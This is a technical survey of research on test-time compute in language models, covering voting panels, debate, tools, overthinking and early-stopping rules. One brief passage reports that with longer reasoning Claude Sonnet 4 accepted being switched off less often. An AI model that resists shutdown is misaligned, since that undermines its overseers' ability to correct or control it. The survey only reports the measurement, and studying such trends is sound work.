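Different models still vary more than repeated samples from one model. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to misleading questions. The hidden scores of samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote of three hardly reduced the average loss. The same limit applies to repeated calls to one verifier. The average correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated a similar gap. By the effective-sample-size formula, thirty samples from one model were equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be equivalent to 1.65.

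A mix of models with less correlated errors may still do no better than the strongest model alone. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than that of single-model teams on average. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up entirely of the best model, because the weaker members' mistakes offset the gain from variety.

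A developer who does use a panel can benefit from adjusting the number of votes it requires. A panel that screens code for a bank might accept a program only if four of five judges approve, because a bad program does more harm than a needless rejection. Li and Hai used half their items to choose thresholds in this way and tested them on the rest. On their scale, average loss fell from 60.25 with a simple majority to 52.50 when they accounted for the harm each kind of mistake does but treated the judges as independent. Including the measured correlations lowered it to 50.77. Most of the improvement came from accounting for harm, which doesn't require any estimate of correlation.

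### Agents that read each other's answers

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many different answers remain. They calculated an effective team size, which is the number of equally common answers that would be as varied as the answers the copies gave. On a set of hard arithmetic word problems, thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B had an effective size of about 1.8 when they debated and about 6 when each copy saw only its own earlier answer.

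Debate made the answers more alike but not clearly better. On these problems, accuracy rose from about 10% for a single answer to between 26 and 28% for a team after revision, with or without debate. Accuracy with debate was within five points of accuracy without it on all three tasks. In a placebo condition, the copies read answers to unrelated questions, and their answers after revision were about as varied as those of copies that had reread only their own work. The gain therefore seems to come from a second look at the problem. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent. In the Fermi experiments, too, debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but did not change the error that its members shared on each question.

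Teams drawn equally from Qwen, Llama and Ministral kept more variety. The fitted curve's upper limit on effective size rose from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems and from 1.2 to 1.9 on difficult multiple-choice questions. But this measure counts agreement on a right answer as lost variety. Thirty agents that all answer correctly have an effective size of 1, even though no team could be more accurate. The measure is useful for showing that extra agents are redundant, but much less useful for choosing between teams.

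### Tools and outside evidence

A tool can contribute information that is not in the model's reasoning. Ma and Zhang compared new answers from three sources: more reasoning by the same model, programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, and a different model. For each question, they collected eight new answers and replaced the original vote only if at least five of them agreed on a different answer. The accuracy changes for answers from a different model are averages over three pairs of models.

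| Source of the eight answers | Wrong votes they confirmed | Wrong votes they replaced | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | 30.8% | 4.5% | +0.7 |
| Same model, executed programs | 10.6% | 19.9% | +2.1 |
| More accurate model | 16.5% | 41.1% | +8.6 |
| Less accurate model | 21.7% | 13.7% | −1.2 |

In the remaining cases, the eight answers were too divided or too few were usable. More reasoning by the same model was far more likely to repeat a wrong answer than to replace it, as we would expect if the question itself misleads the model. Programs repeated the error much less often. When Ma and Zhang required six programs to agree instead of five, the vote never changed from right to wrong, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points.

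Running the programs seems to help beyond the effect of asking for the answer in another form. In an earlier test with gpt-oss-20b, the researchers took one set of programs and either ran them or had the model predict what they would print. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.8 to 6.5), while the predictions never overturned a vote. The result rests on changes to only five distinct questions. Another drawback of programs is that for 29% of the wrong votes, fewer than five of the eight produced a usable answer.

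Adding a more accurate model's answers to a vote can raise accuracy a lot without beating that model alone. Adding Qwen3-30B's answers to the vote of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%, but Qwen3-30B scored 84.0% with the same eight answers alone, so the smaller model's 16 samples were unnecessary. Combining Qwen3-30B with gpt-oss-20b, which is nearly as accurate, scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, with an interval from −0.7 to +4.4. The choice of model was also important in AIMO 3, where it mattered more than any prompt. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of 31.0 problems with eight attempts at each, but scored 26 in one run with 32 attempts because each attempt had less time.

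Evidence from outside the model, such as the text of a statute or a new measurement, can correct a false belief that every sample shares. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in such evidence, not from consensus. Its voting results support the point about consensus but do not show how much grounding would help. Documents can also cause shared errors. If every candidate reads the same outdated statute, they may all make the same mistake, much as the misleading task descriptions in He and colleagues' experiment affected both the programs and the tests.

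A developer can judge any of these sources by counting, on questions with known answers, how many wrong votes it corrects and how many right ones it overturns. The comparison should include the best single model with the same total compute. It also needs many questions. If the vote is wrong a fifth of the time, 150 questions contain only about 30 wrong votes, and a source that corrects 20% of them differs from one that corrects 10% by three questions.

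## Longer reasoning that lowers accuracy

Overthinking is reasoning past the point where it helps, and it can make a single candidate worse while the model is still writing it. Researchers use the word for two different problems. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) separates them by finding the earliest point in a chain of reasoning from which the model can give the right answer. In verbose overthinking, the model keeps writing after that point and still ends with the right answer, so it only wastes computation. In harmful overthinking, it ends with a wrong answer. The wasted computation is easy to measure, but showing that extra reasoning caused an error is much harder.

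### Why long chains are wrong more often

Hard questions take more steps and produce more mistakes. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models wrote longer reasoning on questions they got wrong, and suggested that those questions were probably more complex. In that case, longer reasoning would be less accurate on average even if every extra step helped.

Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) made this comparison for a range of models. On mathematics benchmarks, the answer with the shortest reasoning chain was on average 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a randomly chosen one. Across all the benchmarks, the answer with the longest chain was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one.

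A chain may be long because the attempt started badly, so even this comparison does not show that length causes errors. Suppose a model finds a sound approach in six attempts out of ten and gives the right answer after 1,000 tokens. In the other four it starts badly and is still wrong at 1,000 tokens, but it recovers in two of them by 5,000 tokens. The short chains are right 100% of the time and the long ones 50%, yet cutting every chain at 1,000 tokens would lower overall accuracy from 80% to 60%.

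To find out whether length does harm, researchers have to set the amount of reasoning themselves, or test one chain at several points.

### Assigned budgets and natural lengths

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. The nine models tested were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

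In the controlled setup, the researchers gave the model a reasoning budget in the prompt and told it to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. In the natural setup, the prompt mentioned no budget. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the shortest answers with the second shortest, and so on. Ranking answers within each question removes differences between questions, but a chain may still be long because it started badly. The controlled setup avoids this problem because the researchers chose the budget before the attempt began. The table shows which models' results clearly changed as reasoning got longer.

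| Task | Budget set by prompt | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with mathematical distractors | All three Claude models declined | Seven of the nine models declined |
| Counting with Python distractors | All three Claude models declined | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined |
| Predicting grades without examples | Four models declined | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini declined |
| Logic puzzles | Four models improved | All nine models declined |

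A counting question might begin by saying that you have an apple and an orange and end by asking how many fruits you have, with one to five irrelevant passages in between. The answer is always 2. The team wrote 2,500 questions with mathematical distractors, such as statements about probability, and 2,500 with snippets of Python code.

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most in the natural setup, dropping from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest when the problem included five mathematical distractors. But its accuracy did not fall this way when the prompt set the reasoning budget. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B also declined in the natural setup, yet with assigned budgets they did better with a little reasoning than with none, and then levelled off. R1's drop is therefore weak evidence that longer reasoning lowered its accuracy. The team also ran a compressed version of R1, which may behave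 differently from the full model.

The evidence for Claude Opus 4 is better. Its accuracy on the mathematical distractors fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% in both setups. With Python distractors and assigned budgets, it fell to about 80%. The instruction to use every token might have pushed the model towards the irrelevant material, so Gema and colleagues also told models that they did not have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still lost accuracy on the mathematical distractors, although Opus 4 lost less than before on the Python ones.

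In the regression task, a model predicted a student's grade from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with actual grades. As the reasoning budget grew, Opus 4's predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors increased. When the prompt included the details and grades of 8 or 16 other students, accuracy no longer declined for any model except o3-mini. These examples gave the models evidence of what affected grades, which they could not get from reasoning alone, however plausible their explanations.

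The natural-length result for the logic puzzles has the same weakness as R1's fall. These 200 puzzles give a list of clues and ask who or what belongs in each position. All nine models did worse in their longer natural attempts, but none of the four that showed a clear trend with assigned budgets got worse as the budget grew. For R1, the paper reports a pronounced decline with assigned budgets in one place and no clear trend in another. In the longest natural attempts, models tried many hypotheses and repeatedly doubted their own deductions. This may be why they failed, or they may have kept going because they were already stuck.

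Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on three standard sets of arithmetic word problems, or on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to such problems. However, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on these questions whatever the budget, so the results provide little evidence about very long chains.

Longer reasoning also changed answers to some questions that have no correct answer. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. For o3, acceptance rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the 15 safety-related tasks showed no clear trend.

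### Testing one chain at several points

To avoid comparing different attempts, Caldarella and colleagues cut each chain at every line break and added a sentence that forced the model to answer immediately. The table gives accuracy for two models on the GPQA science questions and on competition mathematics (AIME 2025). The last column counts a question as solved if the model answered correctly at any cut.

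| Model and test | No reasoning | Full chain | Stopped at first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

Full reasoning was more accurate than no reasoning in every row, so these models did not reason too much overall. But on 20 to 33% of the questions, a model that could have answered correctly partway through its reasoning ended with a wrong answer.

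The last column is an upper limit because it uses the answer key to decide when to stop. It resembles coverage, with cuts in place of separate candidates, and lucky guesses can inflate both. A model that guessed independently among four options at six cuts would be right at least once 82% of the time. Luck matters much less on AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Even there, a right answer at a cut may have been only a tentative guess, and a system without the answer key would have had no way to tell that it should be kept.

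In tests with images, the probability that a chain was still correct fell to about 0.2 roughly 100 steps after it first reached the right answer. Few chains run that long, and those that do are probably the ones already going wrong, so here too the extra length may not be what lowers accuracy.

### Distraction by irrelevant material

The reasoning traces that Gema and colleagues read suggest how models get easy questions wrong. A model mentions the irrelevant details, considers the simple answer, and then returns to the details and tries to use them. A larger reasoning budget gives it more chances to do this.

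The type of distractor matters as well as the amount. Accuracy fell by at most about two points when the inserted remarks were about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment instead of mathematics or code. Models seem to be distracted mainly by material that looks like part of the problem.

Another version disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. When assigned a reasoning budget, o3 did better as the researchers added more distractors. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 was less likely to apply a memorised solution. If so, o3's errors came from familiar wording that suggested the wrong method, and the irrelevant text helped by obscuring that wording.

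### Errors that build up step by step

Many studies report that accuracy follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as reasoning gets longer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, calls this finding consistent and cites Gema and colleagues, among others. That overstates the case, because Gema and colleagues found flat accuracy on arithmetic and improvement in several models on other tasks. *Critical Thinking* (2025) does report a peak in accuracy across a variety of tasks and models.

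Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, explain the shape with a model of a long sum. The sum has T additions, divided evenly over N steps. Splitting it further makes each step easier, but every step is another chance to go wrong. In the simplest version, accuracy is

A(N) = α [(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]^N.

T/C is the chance of setting up a step wrongly, and it depends on the whole problem. T/(NM) is the chance of getting a correctly set-up step wrong, and it shrinks as the steps get smaller. M is the model's ability, C is the difficulty its training prepared it for, and α is a constant. With T = 50, M = 100, C = 5,000 and α = 1, accuracy is about 50% with one step, peaks at 56% with four, and falls to 37% with fifty. Accuracy peaks at longer chains for harder problems and at shorter ones for better models.

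Wu and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy, using small GPT-2 models they trained to do long sums. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The researchers could set the number of steps, so a hidden difference between attempts cannot explain the drop.

The evidence from ordinary language models is less direct. The team tested each model on 30 hard mathematics questions and sampled 60 solutions per question, varying their length as much as possible. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and at 4 for the largest. For the largest model, accuracy was as much as 40 points higher at the best length than at the longest. Choosing the best length after seeing the results probably widened that gap.

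The formula doesn't account for how often reasoning models correct themselves, because Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as ordinary steps. If a check fixes more errors than it introduces, a longer chain can be more reliable than a shorter one. But checking can also do harm. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes cases in which a model had the right answer, abandoned it while verifying it, and continued with longer, incorrect reasoning.

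*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) criticises Wu and colleagues for relying on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty. Its competing theory also predicts a best length that shrinks as models improve, so the inverted U alone cannot confirm Wu and colleagues' explanation.

### Limits of attention

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that each step becomes less reliable as the chain grows. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text when it writes each token. They argue that it spreads more thinly over a long chain, so the model loses track of the exact state of the problem. In their model, the chance of an error at step d is

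ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L,

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ sets how fast it grows, and L is the number of steps over which attention stays usable. For GPT-4o, their fitted values give an error rate of 2% plus 0.1 points for every step. The chance of an error-free chain then drops to 50% at about 22 steps, which they call the deterministic horizon.

Twelve models were tested on puzzles that require rearranging a list by swapping neighbouring items. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. Depending on the model, accuracy fell to 50% at 19 to 31 swaps.

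Guo and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning causes these failures, but their experiment does not establish this. A puzzle that needs 30 swaps is harder than one that needs 10, so difficulty could explain the failures, as it could when long and short chains are compared across questions. When the team encouraged models to reason for longer on the same puzzles, accuracy did not fall. It rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points, which could be chance.

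The evidence about attention is also incomplete. In five open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, but both also change with puzzle depth. The measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the theory needs. Guo and colleagues attribute the rest to weaker attention on key parts of the text, which they did not measure separately.

The practical result is more convincing. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17 to 42% by reasoning alone and 76 to 94% when they could call an exact solver. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length added only 0.9 points. For tasks like these, giving the model a tool helps far more than adjusting the length of its reasoning.

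### Experiments that could separate the explanations

If distraction is the cause, removing the irrelevant material should stop the decline even if the budget stays the same. Philosophical remarks did almost no harm and results on arithmetic were flat, which fits this explanation. Distraction cannot explain the GPT-2 sums, which contain nothing irrelevant.

Accumulated error and fading attention are harder to tell apart because both predict that longer calculations fail more often. One test would take chains that are still correct after 20 steps and have the model do the next 10 either with the full transcript or in a fresh conversation with only the current state. If each step has a fixed error rate, the model should do equally well in both. If attention fades, the values fitted for GPT-4o predict a success rate of 63% with the transcript and 77% without it. A large advantage for the fresh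 conversation would therefore support fading attention, provided the transcript contained no distracting material.

Caldarella and colleagues had a language model classify the mistakes in 4,842 reasoning chains that had lost a right answer on image-based tasks. Most chains went wrong through faulty logic or a new misreading of the image, and calculation errors were not the most common type for any combination of model and benchmark. Calculation errors therefore cannot be the main cause on these tasks, although errors of logic can also build up.

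### Newer models and remedies

All nine models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* date from 2025, and the newest model Guo and colleagues tested was Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. These experiments don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 still fail the counting questions. GPT-6 Astra and the other agents in Bespoke Labs' research tasks kept improving on average over 24 hours, but they ran programs and received scores as they worked, which gave them information that reasoning alone does not provide.

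Whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy probably depends more on a model's training than on its age. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* found that some model families benefit from long reasoning on hard tasks, while others do best with short reasoning at every difficulty, and it attributed the difference to their training. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model did much worse with longer reasoning before it was trained with rewards for the reasoning process as well as the answer. After that training, its accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of about 77%.

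The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports flat or negative returns from longer reasoning on questions that depend on facts. A model that does not know a date will not learn it by reasoning for longer, but it may produce a convincing reason for a wrong one.

A developer can check for harmful overthinking by running the same questions at several reasoning budgets and comparing accuracy. The questions should include the kind of irrelevant material that users supply, since the fault may not appear on clean benchmark problems. If longer reasoning lowers accuracy, the developer can remove the irrelevant material, add worked examples or lower the budget.

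Length can also help to choose among finished candidates if it predicts errors, even if it doesn't cause them. Wu and colleagues group candidates by number of steps, find the three groups whose answers agree most, and take a majority vote within those groups. With two small models, this beat an ordinary majority vote on 100 GPQA questions. But a group can agree because its members share a mistake. A group with only one candidate also always agrees with itself, so the method needs enough candidates in each group.

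## Stopping too early or too late

Shortening a chain of reasoning can prevent overthinking, but it can also cut off work the model still needed. Stopping is premature when more work would still be worth the compute. This can happen at three levels. Within a chain, the model may drop a promising idea before working it out, which researchers call underthinking. The model, or the software running it, may end the whole chain before the model can answer correctly. A system that samples several candidates may stop when another would still be worth the compute.

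The total length of a chain doesn't reveal underthinking, because a long chain may consist of many short attempts. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 7,681 tokens on a math problem and tried 25 separate ideas. The first could have led to the right answer, but the model dropped it after 411 tokens and ended with a wrong guess.

### Ideas dropped too soon

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared right and wrong answers by open reasoning models on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. On average, wrong answers used 3.25 times as many tokens as right ones but switched ideas 5.18 times as often, so each idea got roughly 37% fewer tokens.

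Problem difficulty could explain this pattern, as it could for long chains in general, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the abandoned ideas were any good. They gave two smaller reasoning models the problem, the correct answer and one idea at a time, and asked whether the idea could lead to that answer. Over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one idea that one of the models approved with full confidence.

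This result is weaker than it looks. In a test on 90 ideas, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of the bad ones. If these mistakes were independent, an answer with six ideas, all bad, would get at least one approval 70% of the time. The judges also saw the correct answer, which may have helped them rescue a poor idea.

Changing how often a model switches ideas gives better evidence of whether switching causes errors. Wang and colleagues penalized words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each idea, cutting their odds to about a twentieth. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview, but only from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea did not help (72.4%). Underthinking therefore seems to cause some errors, though apparently few in the stronger model. The penalty also discourages the model from leaving bad ideas,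 not just good ones.

In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to block only the harmful switches. When the model writes a phrase that signals a new idea, a process reward model scores the previous idea. If the score exceeds 0.70, the software deletes the start of the new idea, returns to the previous one and adds a prompt to explore it further. It does this at most three times per problem. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 without SmartSwitch and the change in points at each score threshold.

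| Model | Accuracy without SmartSwitch | Change at 0.68 | Change at 0.69 | Change at 0.70 | Change at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | +1.1 | +1.1 | +11.1 | +1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | −2.2 | −12.2 | +11.2 | −12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | −3.0 | +0.3 | +7.0 | +0.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | −9.3 | −9.3 | +4.1 | −9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | −6.2 | −6.2 | +7.2 | −6.2 |

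At a threshold of 0.70, SmartSwitch improved every model by 4 to 11 points. At the neighboring thresholds, most of the gain disappeared, and three of the five models did worse than with no intervention. Such a small change in the threshold should affect few decisions, so the 7B model's 23-point drop is hard to explain. The test has only 30 questions, and every SmartSwitch accuracy behind these changes corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. A single run would produce such scores, but the average over 32 runs that the paper describes would rarely do so. Zhang and colleagues also report gains of up to 23.3 points on AIME 2025, but the smallest model's gain there was 16.7 points with their chosen reward model and at most 4.8 with three others. Returning to good ideas may well help, but these results don't reliably show by how much.

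### Signals for ending a chain

Software can cut a chain of reasoning short at any point, but it is hard to know when. A fixed budget sets the limit before the model starts, while other methods set the stopping point as the model writes. A confidence rule interrupts the model for a trial answer and ends the reasoning if the model gives that answer's words a high probability. A stability rule ends it when successive trial answers agree. A trained probe, which needs no trial answers, is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the model can stop.

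Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, calculated how many tokens a perfect stopping signal could save. They took 16 reasoning chains per question from six open models, cut each chain at many points, and sampled 16 answers at every cut. They then calculated the highest accuracy possible at each token budget, which gives a Pareto frontier. With full reasoning, the models answered correctly 72.3% of the time.

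| What the system can choose | Budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | about 73% |
| A token limit for each question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| A stopping point for each chain | 14.2% | about 81% |

The rows rank in this order because each one allows every choice in the row above and adds more, but the sizes of the gaps between them are informative. Chains for the same question differ so much that a limit suited to one may be too short or too long for another. A single limit for every question would do worse than the second row, which gives each question its own limit.

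All three rows assume the system has the measured accuracy at every cut, and chance probably inflates the last row. Suppose a chain has a true accuracy of 50% at each of 20 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will appear about 73% accurate. This effect shows up in Guan and colleagues' own check, where the average drop from the best cut to the end of the chain was 11.1 points with four answers per cut and 9.0 with 16. They also tested one practical method of each kind, and all three fell below their frontiers.

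The frontiers do not show how often a real signal cuts off an answer that would have become correct, but a comparison in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum. If early stopping lowers accuracy by ten points, it lost at least ten points' worth of right answers, and more if it also kept some right answers that further reasoning would have made wrong. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in points, averaged over five mathematics and science benchmarks, followed by the share of tokens saved.

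| Stopping signal | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit in the prompt | −7.6 / 59% | −15.5 / 34% | −27.4 / 56% |
| Stable answers (Answer Convergence) | −22.9 / 82% | −42.4 / 84% | −58.5 / 91% |
| Stable answers and certainty (Dynasor) | −12.1 / 37% | −6.0 / −5% | −2.0 / 3% |
| Confidence (DEER) | −0.1 / 22% | −3.1 / −31% | −0.4 / 22% |
| Repetition, stability and confidence (PUMA) | +2.2 / 36% | +0.4 / 20% | +0.8 / 28% |

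Stability alone, meaning agreement between successive trial answers, was by far the worst signal for when to stop. On both AIME sets, it reduced Qwen3's accuracy from 83.3% to zero. Successive answers can agree because the model has made little progress between them, which makes an early guess look settled. Confidence was much safer, but generating the trial answers uses tokens. On GPQA with the Nemotron model, the confidence rule used more than four times as many tokens as full reasoning.

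PUMA, Min and colleagues' method, prompts the model for a trial answer only when a smaller model detects that the latest reasoning step repeats the one before. It normally stops the reasoning if two trial answers agree, the first has a confidence above 0.98, and the second is not much less confident. PUMA kept or slightly improved average accuracy while saving 20 to 36% of tokens. It may still have lost some answers that would have been right with more reasoning, because the average would not show those losses if stopping early kept at least as many right answers that more reasoning would have made wrong.

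*TERMINATOR* (2026) compares a trained probe's stopping point with the place where the model's final answer first appears in the chain. On one benchmark, the median stop came too early only when the answer appeared in the last 30% of the chain, which happened in 7% of chains. On the harder GPQA questions, the median stop was never early. However, medians can hide many early stops, and the 7% is the share of chains with late answers, not the share of right answers lost.

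These studies therefore don't provide one error rate for comparing all the signals. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the comparison fairer by recording one full chain per question and replaying it for every method. They separate exits that came too early from failures in which the reasoning collapsed or the answers kept changing. Waiting longer would naturally help only with the early exits. They also find that correctness can fall later in a chain by more than random variation explains. This is a problem for methods that search for the shortest sufficient chain by repeatedly halving it, because the search relies on the answer staying correct once it is reached.

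Nguyen and colleagues found that models forced to stop reasoning sometimes kept working on the problem in the answer itself, which reduces the compute saved. Some early answers were correct but had weaker reasoning behind them. Accuracy doesn't measure that loss, but it matters to a user who needs to check the argument. Stability rules also suit code poorly, because a trial program averages around 600 tokens and two correct programs may look different.

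A developer may want a guarantee that early stopping will rarely spoil an answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) notes that Answer Convergence, PUMA and TERMINATOR do not calibrate their stopping rules to such a guarantee. A developer can get a simple one by fixing a rule in advance, running it on randomly chosen questions with known answers, and counting those that full reasoning gets right and early stopping gets wrong. If there are none among 59 questions, the true rate of such errors is below 5% with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only similar questions, and trying several thresholds on the same 59 would weaken it.

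### When another candidate is worth its cost

For sampling, economists have a precise rule. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each new candidate as a box in the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Opening a box costs c and reveals a score, and the searcher can stop at any time and keep the best score so far. If the distribution of scores is known, the searcher should open another box as long as the expected improvement over the best score exceeds c. The stopping threshold τ is the score at which the two are equal:

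E[max(0, v − τ)] = c,

where v is the score of a new candidate. It is enough to look one draw ahead because the best score never falls, so a draw that isn't worth its cost now won't become worthwhile later.

Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and each draw costs 0.02. A new score beats τ with probability 1 − τ, and the average improvement when it does is (1 − τ)/2. The equation becomes

(1 − τ)² / 2 = 0.02,

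so τ = 0.8. One draw in five reaches 0.8, and the search takes five draws on average. The returned score averages 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after paying for the draws. The best fixed number of draws is six, which leaves only 0.737, because a fixed N keeps paying after an excellent first score and gives up after six poor ones.

In practice, the distribution of scores varies between questions and isn't known beforehand. Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm first draws a minimum number of candidates, transforms their scores, and fits an exponential curve to those above the median. It then uses a somewhat longer upper tail than the fitted one. This makes the threshold too high at first, which guards against stopping on too little evidence, and the margin shrinks as more scores arrive. The algorithm also converts scores to a common scale on which anything above the estimated 99th percentile for that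 question counts as fully acceptable.

In tests on 200 prompts with four small language models and two reward models, the algorithm could match best-of-N's acceptance level with 15 to 35% fewer candidates. Acceptance here depends only on the reward model's scores, so the tests did not measure true quality.

The method in *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that scores follow a bell curve with unknown mean and spread. It estimates the mean and spread from three candidates, then updates the estimates after each new candidate. It continues, up to a limit of 32 candidates, only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for drawing another. The expected gain includes the value of information from later draws. Wan and colleagues report up to 80% fewer samples, and their mathematics tests measured correctness as well as scores. The table gives results with one of their two reward models.

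| Model | Accuracy, best-of-32 | Accuracy, BEACON | Candidates drawn by BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

The comparison with N = 32 may overstate the savings, since a smaller fixed N might have done nearly as well. But Wan and colleagues also found that BEACON was more accurate than best-of-N when both drew the same number of candidates on average. BEACON adds waiting time because each decision to stop or continue depends on earlier scores. Drawing four candidates at a time made it 2.3 times as fast but raised the average number drawn from 15.8 to 17.2.

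Assuming that scores follow a bell curve can make BEACON stop too early. If a model is right 5% of the time, its first three candidates are all wrong 86% of the time. When those wrong answers get similar scores, BEACON estimates a small spread and therefore little gain from another draw. A rare right answer with a much higher score doesn't fit the curve, so BEACON may stop before finding one.

### When the score is not the goal

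The stopping rule is optimal for the proxy score, so it can fail when the evaluator is flawed. If the evaluator overrates an answer, the search stops there, whereas in best-of-N a later candidate could still outscore it. If no overrated answer appears early, the rule may keep generating candidates to raise the score without improving the answer.

In the earlier constructed example of best-of-N, answers in the top 1% of scores had a quality of 0.2, while those between the median and the 99th percentile had a quality of 0.8. If a candidate's score is its rank, expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1, scores are uniformly distributed and the same formula gives the threshold.

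| Cost per draw | Stop at | Average draws | Average score | True quality | True quality of best-of-N with as many draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0.00125 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

As computation gets cheaper, the rule searches for longer and returns worse answers. At a threshold of 0.99, it rejects every good answer. Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm would do the same here if a user demanded a fully acceptable answer and the algorithm estimated the 99th percentile exactly.

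Better estimates of the score distribution can't fix this, because the scores themselves don't reliably measure quality. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a miscalibrated reward model can make BEACON stop at the wrong time. A developer can measure true quality at several thresholds on questions with known answers and choose the best threshold, just as with a cap on N. The cost of computation limits how strict the threshold can be, but it shouldn't be the only factor in setting it.

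### Votes that agree too soon

A system that uses majority voting can also save samples by stopping once the early votes agree. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over many samples would almost certainly be right. If the system stops as soon as one answer leads by three votes, it needs about eight votes on average but returns the wrong answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of 12 cuts the error below 1% but takes 59 votes on average.

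If the model were right only 30% of the time, a larger lead would instead make the system more likely to return the wrong answer. Early agreement looks the same in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the votes on one question whether the system stopped too early or more sampling would have been wasted.

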